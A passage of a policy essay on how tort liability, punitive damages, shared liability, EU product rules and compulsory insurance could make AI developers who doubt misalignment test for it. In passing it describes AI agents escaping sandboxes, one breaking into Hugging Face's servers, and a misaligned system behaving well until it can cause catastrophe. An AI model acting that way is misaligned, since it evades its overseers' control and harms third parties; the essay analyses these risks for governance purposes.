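$N$ is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. $C_P$ is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and $C_T$ is the total compensable harm the system could be expected to cause, so the first fraction is the plaintiff's share of that harm. $E_P$ measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of disaster. It is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of disaster, and lower if they reduce the risk of disaster by less. $E_A$ is the average of this measure over all the compensable harms.

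We can calculate $N$ from figures Weil gave Filan. Suppose the system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million per life, the first risk comes to $1 billion and the second to $80 billion, as in his earlier example, so $N$ is $81 billion. Suppose also that the expected compensable harm is $100 million, and one patient's injuries account for $5 million of it. If her injury has the average link to the larger danger, she receives 5% of $81 billion, or $4.05 billion, on top of her $5 million. If the link is half as strong as average, she receives about $2 billion.

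The developer can't reduce this bill by sincerely believing that the risk was zero. Weil defines $N$ as the estimate a reasonable person would make with all the information the developer had or should have had. He suggests that evaluators could help juries estimate it by testing whether the system could carry out particular catastrophes and how likely it would be to try.

The proposal could also give the dismissive chief executive enough reason to take precautions even if he doesn't expect a catastrophe. The prospect of a small accident, followed by a jury that thinks it could have been far worse, could be enough. If he puts the chance of a $4 billion award at 1%, and his company could pay it, eliminating that risk is worth $40 million to him, twice the price of the monitoring system.

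The developer may also expect to win the argument in court, where he could call experts who share his view, some with impressive credentials. Filan raised this difficulty, and Weil replied that juries don't have to be accurate in every case as long as their awards roughly track the risk on average. But nobody has shown that juries could do this when experts' probability estimates differ by factors of thousands.

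### Three obstacles to the proposal

Weil acknowledges that courts currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so merely negligent developers wouldn't pay them. State legislatures could relax this requirement.

The Constitution also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation, and state legislatures can't change that. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If all the patients in the clinical trial shared $100 million in compensation, Weil's formula would add $81 billion, or 810 times as much. A limit of nine times would cut the punitive damages to $900 million. A plaintiff could argue for more by citing *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have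 cost its victim far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit, and in Weil's cases that would include nearly all the potential victims.

The third obstacle is that smaller accidents have to come first, and often. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times as large as the most a company could insure. He told Filan that existing policies stop at around $10 billion. At that limit, damages could cover a harm of $10 trillion, or a million deaths at $10 million each. With only near misses at a rate of ten per catastrophe, they could cover 10,000 deaths. Covering extinction, a loss of $80 quadrillion, would require eight million near misses per catastrophe.

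A misaligned system might produce few or no near misses if it behaved well until it could do serious damage. Developers could also reduce near misses without making their systems safer. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that companies might have a strong incentive to remove the warning signs and leave the larger danger in place. This is why his formula would make developers pay more for injuries closely linked to that danger. But someone has to measure that link, and Weil says the methods for doing so still need work.

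### Can a developer be reckless about a risk he doesn't believe in?

A developer who sincerely disbelieves in a danger can still be liable for negligence, but may have a good defence to punitive damages. The rules on punitive damages vary by state. California, where people have filed many of the current lawsuits against AI developers, allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. In an accident case, malice usually means a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. The plaintiff must also trace the malice to an officer, director or managing agent of the company, so the chief executive's state of mind matters. A chief executive who honestly thought the danger was imaginary probably didn't consciously disregard it.

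The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many courts follow, defines recklessness more broadly. A person can be reckless if he knows facts that would make the danger obvious to someone else in his position, and if the precaution was so little burden compared with the danger that skipping it showed indifference. A developer who knew such facts could therefore be reckless even if he didn't believe in the danger.

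Published test results and warnings can supply those facts. Suppose the outside evaluators write to the chief executive that his agent escaped its sandbox and seems likely to do so again. He could no longer claim ignorance of the problem, but he could still say that he read the letter and honestly disagreed, and a California jury would have to decide whether to believe him. Repeated warnings would make him harder to believe. Menlove had five weeks of them, and his remark that he would chance it suggests he understood the danger. Test results for a competitor's model would count for less, because the chief executive could say that his own model was different.

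The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason not to test for dangers. Ramakrishnan warns that a company that tests for a danger creates evidence that it knew about it, which exposes the company to punitive damages. Lawyers who might tell a worried company to test thoroughly might tell a dismissive one to avoid putting its doubts in writing. A chief executive who expects no accident already sees no benefit in testing, and the legal risk is a further reason to avoid it. Ramakrishnan therefore calls relying on liability alone "in certain respects perverse" and wants the government or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate.

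Negligence law penalises ignorance to some extent, since failing to test can itself be careless. But a developer who expects no accident won't fear that penalty either. If a law requires outside tests, he can't avoid learning the results, and ignoring the evaluators' report would make punitive damages more likely.

### Making competitors share the bill

Punitive damages can't deter a company beyond what it has to lose. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when an AI company causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the other frontier companies should pay the rest. State funds already do something similar when an insurance company fails. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, based on a formula that might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

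Suppose the dismissive chief executive's company has $2 billion and causes a $10 billion accident. Four competitors would have to pay the other $8 billion. A $20 million monitoring system at his company would save them $64 million in expected payments, so they could buy it for him and still be $44 million better off. He might well accept, since he would lose little by using a free monitoring system, even if he thinks it is useless. He would be less likely to accept ten weeks of free tests, because they would delay his release.

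The scheme cleverly gives worried companies a financial reason to restrain the least worried one. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and audits, and to share tools for controlling dangerous AI. He suggests exempting them from competition law so that they can. But if the competitors also dismissed misalignment, they would see nothing to gain from intervening. The scheme also doesn't by itself let them inspect another company's models.

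Sharing the bill could make companies less careful, since others would pay part of it, a problem known as moral hazard. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before anyone else pays, so its own loss would be the same as it is now. He also hopes the formula for dividing the bill will reward safer companies. But the inputs he suggests mostly measure size, so a careful company and a dismissive one with similar models and revenue would owe the same.

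The scheme's main weakness, as Friedman acknowledges, is that competitors share the damages only after a court has found a developer liable. If courts rarely do so, competitors have little to fear. The scheme also assumes that competitors can pay. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and a disaster on that scale could bankrupt them all. Weil's other remedy, compulsory insurance, would involve an insurer from outside the industry before any accident.

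### What changes in Europe on 9 December

Software, including AI systems, counts as a product under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to new products from 9 December 2026. American courts have left that question open. Under the directive, a victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, regardless of what the developer believed.

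The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court will also presume a defect if the product plainly malfunctioned in ordinary use, unless the developer can show otherwise. But a developer only has to disclose evidence it has, so a developer that never tested for misalignment has no test results to hand over.

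A developer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. Under the Directive, this means the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company itself knew. A developer who had ignored published research on misalignment therefore couldn't plead ignorance. Countries may remove this defence in some circumstances.

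Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or the loss of personal data files. If an agent disabled a medical device and injured a patient, the patient could sue. But if it broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, that company would have to rely on other laws. The Directive also excludes near misses, because it compensates only actual damage. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims who sue for negligence, but abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

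### What Americans are suing over

The most important American ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued after her teenage son, who had been talking to one of the company's chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims, including some for product liability. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

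Many other cases concern OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety tests to one week so that it could release GPT-4o a day before a Google launch. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, and it blamed any harm on the boy's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The article also describes other suits over a murder-suicide in Connecticut and a mass shooting at Florida State University.

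More suits followed in October 2026. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day, and many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* describes another, filed on 27 October by the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a schedule for coming off her medicine. No court had ruled on their claims when the article appeared.

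In a broad sense, several of these cases are about misalignment, since OpenAI presumably didn't intend ChatGPT to encourage suicide. But none of them depends on a model having escaped control, hidden its actions or resisted being switched off. The arguments are about whether the company designed the chatbot badly, tested it too little or failed to protect vulnerable users. If a case about an escaped agent reaches a California court, a recent state law will prevent the developer from using the agent's autonomy as a defence.

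Lawsuits over users' suicides probably give a developer that dismisses misalignment a reason to test how its chatbot responds to suicidal users, because it can see that such deaths happen and that families sue. It has no similar record of lawsuits over loss of control to learn from.

The Raine case could still affect tests for other dangers. If a jury decided that one week of safety testing was negligent, a developer's lawyers would have a strong reason to object if its chief executive wanted to test a powerful agent for an afternoon. But OpenAI could avoid such a verdict by settling, as Character Technologies and Google did.

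## Can an insurer's judgment replace the developer's?

Gabriel Weil, now at the University of Houston, wants the law to make AI developers insure against the harm they might cause. A chief executive who expects no accident can ignore the threat of a lawsuit, but would still have to pay the insurance premium. The insurer has its own reason to find out how likely an accident is. Weil argues in AI Frontiers that an insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the customer if it charges too much.

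For example, the monitoring system that the dismissive chief executive declined to buy cost $20 million and would have cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.2%. We can treat these as yearly figures. An insurer that makes the same estimate expects to pay out an average of $100 million a year without the system and $20 million with it. If the premium equals the expected payout, ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit, the system saves the developer $80 million in premiums, or $60 million after paying for the system. The chief executive could therefore buy the system to get the discount, even while thinking the insurer is foolish to worry about rogue agents.

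Insurance can turn a chief executive's disbelief in misalignment into a reason to test for it. Suppose the insurer can't tell from the log of his agent's escape whether the sandbox or the agent was to blame. It adds $50 million to the premium and offers to remove the charge if ten weeks of disguised tests find nothing worse. Weil calls this kind of surcharge "a tax on opacity and misalignment". A chief executive who is sure that his agent is ordinary software expects a clean result and sees the tests as an easy way to save money. Under liability alone, he has a reason not to test, because the results could become evidence against him.

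Under Weil's proposal, a policy would last a year and cover all the developer's operations rather than one model. The insurer would reassess the risk after a new training run, a decision to publish a model's weights or an unexpected new ability. It could also make cover conditional on fixing a fault. In principle, the insurer could take over all four decisions. It would choose which risks to price, how much testing it needed and what the results meant, and it could stop the developer from operating by refusing cover.

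### Why the law has to require cover

The dismissive chief executive thinks the accident is 100 times less likely than it is, so he values $10 billion of cover at about $1 million a year and won't pay $100 million for it. A company with only $2 billion to lose has even less reason to buy, because most of the payout would go to victims it could never have compensated itself. If insurance were optional, the developers who most needed an insurer's judgment of their risk would be the least likely to buy cover.

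Weil suggests that Congress add the requirement to the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for licensed verifiers. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay their claims, which it already knows how to do in other industries. It wouldn't have to judge which models were safe.

A mandate would also need to be backed by liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in their *Liability and Insurance Comments* on a draft report about AI policy in California, warned that insurance probably won't work without it. An insurer pays only what its customer owes. If victims of the $10 billion accident had only a one-in-ten chance of winning in court, the insurer would expect the monitoring system to save it $8 million rather than $80 million, and an $8 million discount wouldn't cover the system's price.

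### What makes insurers reduce harm

Insurance doesn't always make an industry safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) tries to explain when it does. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and could gain from a mandate, although it did not fund the paper.

He begins with the reasons uninsured companies take too little care, because an insurer would have nothing to correct if they already took the right amount. He finds that frontier AI developers are racing for customers, that rivals can copy the results of expensive safety research, and that one company's disaster could ruin the whole industry's reputation. Developers may also expect the government to rescue an industry it considers vital.

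Overconfidence is another of these distortions. Research on insurance purchases suggests that people often treat a very small chance of disaster as zero. Technology founders tend to be more optimistic and overconfident than other people, and their investors reward large gambles. Trout adds that the company most willing to build powerful agents quickly is probably the one that most underestimates the danger, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Companies would soon correct this mistake if accidents were frequent, but when accidents are rare, the first may not happen until it is too late.

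Insurers can make such errors too, but estimating risk is their business, and those that do it badly tend to go bankrupt. They usually charge more when they are unsure. European rules also require them to hold enough money to be 99.5% confident of surviving a year's foreseeable losses, which forces them to consider disasters they expect only once in 200 years.

Trout used to think the main problem was that developers couldn't pay for a catastrophe. He changed his mind after comparing their finances with the most insurance a company can buy, which he puts at about $20 billion. Alphabet or Microsoft could pay that themselves, although smaller developers such as Mistral probably couldn't. He guesses that Sam Altman or Elon Musk wouldn't behave very differently if his company had to keep $20 billion in cash. If Trout is right, requiring developers to hold enough money would do little about their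 disbelief in misalignment. The money would be available after an accident, but nobody other than the developer would have estimated how likely the accident was.

The insurer's efforts must be weighed against the moral hazard that insurance creates. An insurer can counter this by leaving the developer to pay part of each loss, charging less for better precautions, inspecting the developer's operations or refusing cover. It may also pay for safety research. Trout finds that insurers make the most effort when they cover a few large companies against very large losses, and when they specialise in one industry. They also invest more in prevention if they cannot lose customers to a competitor after making them safer.

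Pollution insurance broadly fits this pattern. It sometimes makes companies more careless about small, frequent spills, but it tends to reduce harm from serious accidents. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, reports one of the clearest results. When an American state ended its fund for cleaning up leaks from underground fuel tanks, and owners had to rely on private insurers, costly leaks fell by more than 20%. But an insurer can easily find out a fuel tank's age and material, and it has no comparable way to measure an AI agent's willingness to escape.

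### The mandate Trout proposes

Trout uses these conditions to compare two possible laws.

| | A mandate he expects to fail | The mandate he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few developers of the most advanced models |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, including small accidents | Specific catastrophes, which the insurer can't exclude |
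| Minimum amount | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Who can provide it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | A financially strong insurer that the developer doesn't own |

Under the broad mandate, insurers could offer small policies, wait for claims and adjust their prices later. They can't do this when the first claim might be for $2 billion, so they would have to study the danger in advance.

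The ban on subsidiaries matters most for a developer that dismisses misalignment risk. Many large companies own a "captive", an insurer whose only customer is its parent. A captive could satisfy a weak mandate on paper, but the same chief executive would ultimately control both companies, so the premium would reflect his own forecast of the risk.

Insurers might refuse to sell the cover that Trout wants. Those he spoke to suggested they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for policies of a few hundred million dollars, at least twelve times the usual rate for cyber insurance. He expects the market to fail above $500 million. He therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they don't, the government would threaten to make existing insurers cover the developers jointly. Either way, there would probably be only one insurer.

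A $2 billion policy might still be too small to change the dismissive chief executive's mind about the monitoring system. The insurer would expect the system to save it $16 million a year, so it couldn't offer a discount that covered the $20 million price. The developer would bear the other $8 billion of damage, but the chief executive thinks the accident is so unlikely that he hardly counts it. The discount could cover the price only if the policy were worth at least $2.5 billion. With a smaller policy, the insurer would have to make the system a condition of cover.

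Trout also wants strict liability for these catastrophes. Under a negligence rule, a single insurer covering the whole industry might prefer to keep everyone's standards modest, because better precautions at one company could make the others look careless. Strict liability would make preventing accidents a surer way for the insurer to save money than arguing about standards.

### What happened with nuclear power

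The proposal borrows heavily from American nuclear insurance. Insurers wouldn't cover reactors in the nuclear industry's early days. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability and promised government money for damage beyond what private insurance would cover. Insurers then formed pools to share the risk, even though no commercial reactor had yet had an accident.

Congress later made the operators responsible for most of what the government had promised to pay. Since 2024, each plant site has needed $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must then pay a share of the rest, up to about $158 million for each reactor it runs. Together, the two layers provide around $16 billion. The second layer, much like Friedman's plan for sharing the bill among AI companies, gives each operator a financial reason to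 want the others to be careful.

American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the first layer of cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums according to what it finds. Yet it was already insuring the industry when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. Nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without it, but Trout admits that sceptics have some reason for doubt.

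The larger change came after the accident, when the operators realised that one careless company could turn the public against all of them. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, grades them and recommends improvements. They also formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells policies only to members of the institute. The institute's inspections affect the premium. In one case, the institute gave damaging information about a plant owner to the federal regulator, and two of the company's top executives lost their jobs. Trout considers this an unusually successful example of self-regulation, partly because the regulator can revoke an operator's licence if peer pressure fails.

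The success may not carry over to misalignment, because the mutual mainly insures operators against damage to their own plants and the cost of shutdowns, while American Nuclear Insurers covers harm to the neighbours. The most impressive inspections therefore address losses that operators already had reason to fear, much as the chemical companies cut accidents but not pollution. The operators also formed the mutual only after a meltdown had shown them the danger. A mandate for AI would have to work on developers who had seen nothing comparable, or who had seen an incident and attributed it to the sandbox.

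### What cyber insurers achieved

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison in some ways, since it covers software and the threats change quickly. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) uses the record of cyber insurance to argue against relying on insurers for AI safety.

Part of their evidence comes from more than sixty interviews that they and Daniel Woods conducted for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022). After a break-in, lawyers approved by the company's insurer often direct the technical investigation. The researchers found that these lawyers often told investigators not to write a final report, in case someone suing the company obtained it. Having no report could reduce the damages the company owed, but it also made it harder for the company and its insurer to learn how to prevent the next break-in. An AI insurer could do the same with the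 log of an agent's escape.

Insurers also struggled to measure how well each customer protected itself. In Trout's summary, Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to face a similar problem and to rely on cruder signs of risk, such as a company's size and the sector it serves. The dismissive chief executive couldn't lower a premium based on those signs by testing his agent. Trout replies that such a premium would still make rapid expansion more expensive, which could help if competition is pushing companies to release too much too soon. But it would slow the worried developer as much as the dismissive one.

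There is some evidence on the other side. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, standard across industry. Some insurers refused to cover companies without it. They could do this without precisely estimating each customer's risk, because they knew the precaution worked and could check whether a customer had it. An AI insurer could similarly require continuous monitoring or a well-built sandbox, but it would be harder to require a cure for misalignment, because nobody has one.

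Cyber insurers have also made money without necessarily making their customers safer. Two huge cyberattacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread worldwide in 2017, yet American cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of what they collected in premiums that year. Trout takes this as a sign that they priced the market as a whole fairly well, helped by policies that excluded many catastrophes. Pricing the whole market well is enough to keep an insurer in business, but a developer will change its behaviour only if its premium also depends on its precautions.

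### What insurers sell in 2026

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that most of the risk from AI agents falls under general liability, professional and cyber policies that neither mention it nor price it. Insurers call this unintended coverage silent cover. If a policy's wording is ambiguous, American courts tend to decide in the customer's favour. The report's contributors include Weil and people from insurance companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, though they don't all endorse every claim.

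Insurers have begun to remove this cover. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, available from January 2026. An exclusion protects the insurer from a danger it hasn't priced, but it also removes the insurer's financial reason to prevent that danger. Unless the developer buys separate cover, it again relies on its own forecast.

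Several specialists now offer separate cover for AI, including AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch, according to an AIUC employee writing for the Institute for Law & AI. Established insurers such as Munich Re, which has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, also sell it. AIUC combines its insurance with a standard for AI agents, so a customer can have its agent tested for problems such as leaking data or taking unauthorised actions. Customers have a commercial reason to buy a policy, because it can reassure a bank that is nervous about using an agent.

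In December 2025, Trout wrote that these products covered only small and medium-sized accidents, mostly affecting the customers of AI companies. The largest developers can buy more insurance, but not enough to cover a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 3% of the accident in our example. Trout and colleagues think policies worth billions are possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

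No insurer appears to sell a policy designed for a serious loss of control. If an agent damaged a few computers belonging to a stranger, the developer's existing insurance might pay, unless it excluded AI. For larger disasters, Trout and colleagues say the industry would need new institutions, possibly including a mutual insurer for developers and government support. A mandate to carry such insurance would therefore have to create most of the market for it.

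### Why should the insurer know better?

Weil's argument works only if the insurer takes misalignment more seriously than the developer does. The table shows how much the developer's yearly premium would fall if it installed the monitoring system, for different insurer estimates of the risk.

| Insurer's estimate of the risk | Premium without the system | Premium with the system | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
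| Correct (1%, falling to 0.2%) | $100 million | $20 million | $80 million |
| 4 times too low | $25 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| 100 times too low | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |

The saving still covers the system's price if the insurer underestimates the risk by up to a factor of four. That is little room for error when experts disagree by factors of thousands. An insurer as dismissive as the chief executive would charge him only $1 million, leaving him free to go without the system.

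Some insurers may already be too relaxed. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

An insurer that charged too little would be slow to learn this from experience. If five developers each have a 1% chance of the accident every year, there is a 61% chance that none of them has one in ten years. During that time, an insurer charging $1 million would seem to be right, while a careful competitor charging $100 million would probably have no customers. The underwriter who set the low price might have changed jobs before the first claim arrived. If developers can choose among several insurers,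 they will tend to choose the one that most underestimates the danger. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, with the most optimistic insurer taking the place of the most optimistic developer.

Weil replies that insurers have covered new risks before without a record of past accidents. They insured satellites before there was a history of failed launches, and reactors before any had melted down. He argues that insurers don't need an exact probability to set a premium they are willing to accept, and that they can charge a high one when the evidence is thin. They could base it on what a model can do, how it performs in safety tests and how widely the developer uses it. But reactors are a weaker precedent than he suggests, because private insurers wouldn't cover them until the government intervened.

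Trout reviewed past disasters and found that insurers usually cope with dangers they have identified, even when they are unsure how likely those dangers are. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and came through Covid-19 fairly well. Insurers who covered businesses for lost income had not considered long lockdowns and suffered heavy losses, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 similarly surprised those who covered terrorism. A mandate that named loss of control would make the insurer consider that danger even if the developer had left it off the list, though the insurer could still put its probability close to zero.

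A single insurer would prevent insurers from competing to charge the least, but everyone would then depend on one organisation's judgment. If it were too pessimistic, it could stop useful systems as well as dangerous ones. Weil accepts that some developers may have to slow down because they can't afford the premium, and says the system should work this way. He is right if the premium reflects the real danger, but an insurer that charges mainly for its own uncertainty could stop a safe developer too.

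A mutual raises another problem because the developers would own it. Trout prefers a mutual partly because its members could lend it their engineers and police one another. This might work well if four worried companies were policing one dismissive one. But if most of the owners agreed with LeCun, the mutual could set a low premium based on their shared opinion. Having outside insurers cover the developers jointly, with the insurers' own money at risk, would be a safer way to correct disbelief, although Trout ranks this option second and expects it to cost more.

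Weil would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. Outsiders could then see whether an insurer had studied misalignment or just assumed it wasn't a risk. But an insurer that honestly shared the chief executive's view might not have said anything false.

### Losses no insurer can pay

An insurer that covers the first $10 billion of damage loses the same amount whether an accident costs $10 billion or kills everybody. Weil concedes that for the most extreme and unlikely disasters, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would keep public oversight for those risks and use the other measures he favours, such as punitive damages after near misses.

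He also argues that insurance would help indirectly, because many precautions reduce both kinds of loss. Better containment might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face and would also make a much worse escape harder. The argument is plausible for sandboxes, monitoring and security against theft. It is less convincing for a system that behaves well until it can do enormous damage, because cheaper insurance against ordinary accidents gives the developer little reason to look for that kind of misalignment.

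AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests using catastrophe bonds to draw on investors as well as insurers. Investors put up money, which a separate company holds in safe assets, and the developer pays them a regular fee. If a defined catastrophe happens, the investors can lose that money. Because they hand it over at the start, they can't fail to pay later. Regulators could require developers to hold a minimum amount of this cover to be licensed. The size of the fee would also reflect the investors' view of the risk rather than the developer's, as long as the investors believed that a court or market would still be working when the bond came due.

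## What does a developer do when it complies without believing?

Laws, contracts and insurers can require a developer to test for misalignment, but the developer's own staff usually do much of the testing. A chief executive who thinks the tests are pointless still decides who runs them, how much time the testers get, and what happens when they find something odd.

Suppose a rule requires 20 working days of tests for loss of control before a release, followed by a written report. The dismissive chief executive from the earlier example might respond in one of three ways.

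A developer that doesn't believe misalignment is a risk might still make a sincere effort to comply. Many engineers work carefully on questions they find silly, and many companies obey the law because it is the law. In that case, the developer's staff would disguise the tests as ordinary work and follow up strange results. If an agent had escaped its sandbox, they would find the log and include it in the report.

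The developer might do the least that satisfies the rule's text. For example, it might have two qualified people run public tests for 20 days and stop when the time is up. Every sentence in their report would be true, but they would never find the log, because the rule didn't require them to look for it.

Or the developer might deceive the regulator. His staff could find the log and leave it out, train the agent until it passes the named tests, or report tests they never ran. He could do this without believing in the danger. If he regards the tests as a formality, he may think inventing a result is no worse than backdating a form.

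| | The company's report | If the regulator repeats the same tests | If somebody examines the logs or the agent's daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere effort | Contains bad news | Same results | Same problems as in the report |
| The least the text allows | Clean and true | Same results | Problems the report doesn't mention |
| Deception | Clean and false | Perhaps the same results, if the company trained the agent to pass | Problems, and perhaps signs that somebody hid them |

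From the reports alone, an outsider couldn't tell minimal compliance from deception.

### Rules that make companies plan

Many industries have management-based regulation, meaning rules that require a company to study its own hazards, write a plan for dealing with them and follow it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, found such rules most useful where the government can't easily measure the harm and where companies differ too much for one technical rule. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI fits this description. They compare the rules to a dog's leash, which leaves the dog room to explore but protects other people only while somebody holds it.

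California's SB 53 and Europe's Code of Practice both take roughly this form, so the older research is relevant to them. Coglianese and Lazer describe a company that first decides whether to study its hazards, at a cost of $C_p$, and then whether to act on what it found, for a payoff $M$ that may be negative. Before the study, it has only an expectation of that payoff, $E(M)$. Without a law, the company studies its hazards if $E(M)$ exceeds $C_p$, and then acts if $M$ turns out to be positive.

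| | Acting on the findings pays | Acting on the findings doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Company expects the study to pay | No rule needed | The law must make it act |
| Company expects the study not to pay | The law must make it study | The law must make it do both |

Massachusetts designed its Toxics Use Reduction Act for companies in the bottom left of the table. Plants that use large amounts of toxic chemicals must write a plan for using less, and a state-authorised planner must certify it. The Act doesn't require them to carry out the plan, but in one survey about 80% of plants reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Presumably some of those projects saved money, and the plants hadn't found them earlier because looking was expensive.

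This is encouraging, because a dismissive developer may also find something useful once the law makes him look. If the tests reveal a badly built sandbox, he will gladly repair it. But his estimate of $M$ depends on how he interprets the result. If he blames the sandbox for the escape, he will still think retraining the agent is a waste of three months. For misalignment, he is therefore in the bottom right of the table, which Coglianese and Lazer think is the most common case and the most demanding for a regulator.

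It is risky to make companies fix the hazards they find without also requiring them to look. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that a study will reveal an improvement worth $1 million to it. The company will pay up to $100,000 for the study. Now add a 10% chance that the study reveals a hazard which the regulator will force the company to spend $2 million on fixing. The study's expected value falls to minus $100,000, so the company would rather not run it. SB 53 encourages some of this behaviour because it holds developers firmly to their own promises but sets few requirements for how hard they must look for hazards before making them.

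### What happened when the law required plans

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) is the largest test of planning laws. Fourteen American states adopted such laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, which let Lori Bennear compare plants that had to plan with plants elsewhere that didn't. Her data covered just over 31,000 plants. Those under the planning laws reduced the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than the others did, and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place.

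Her result is more encouraging than the studies of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, which found no such benefit for pollution. It is a weak guide to AI partly because it measures pollution by total weight, which counts a mild chemical the same as a very poisonous one. The plants also reported their own releases, and *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can push reported pollution up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Still, the plants had releases they could weigh and report, and a developer testing for misalignment has no equivalent.

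Food safety is a closer parallel, since inspectors can't see bacteria. In the 1990s, American regulators began requiring food companies to identify the points in production where they could remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, set a limit for each point and keep records. The early results were poor. Three years into the programme for fish, most processors still had plans that broke the rules, according to Coglianese and Lazer. Inspectors came once a year, and about half the time the production line wasn't running, so they read the paperwork instead.

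Meat plants had government inspectors on site all the time, but the inspectors had spent their careers inspecting carcasses by sight and smell. They could check whether a plant followed its plan, but generally lacked the training to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought it could take up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and those evaluators will need the expertise to criticise a plan as well as access to the company.

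Coglianese and Lazer add that a company gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors would never find, especially if it would be expensive to fix. Planning rules rely on the company knowing more than the government, but this also lets the company leave hazards out of its plan undetected. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, reviewed several such programmes and concluded that they can help, but not reliably enough to be the main way of protecting the environment.

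### How much did commitment explain?

Some companies do much more than the law requires, and it would be useful to know whether this is because their managers care. Robert Kagan, Neil Gunningham and Dorothy Thornton studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand and found five types of management, according to Coglianese and Nash's summary. "True believers" looked for improvements that no law demanded, while "environmental laggards" resisted even their legal duties. Between them were strategists, committed compliers and reluctant compliers.

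The three researchers published their main results in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (2003). Over about three decades, stricter rules and political pressure had greatly reduced pollution at the mills and narrowed the gap between the cleanest and dirtiest mills. Most had done more than the law required in some respect. Regulation didn't explain the remaining differences, which had more to do with management style and pressure from neighbours and campaigners. The cost of new equipment limited what even the keenest managers did.

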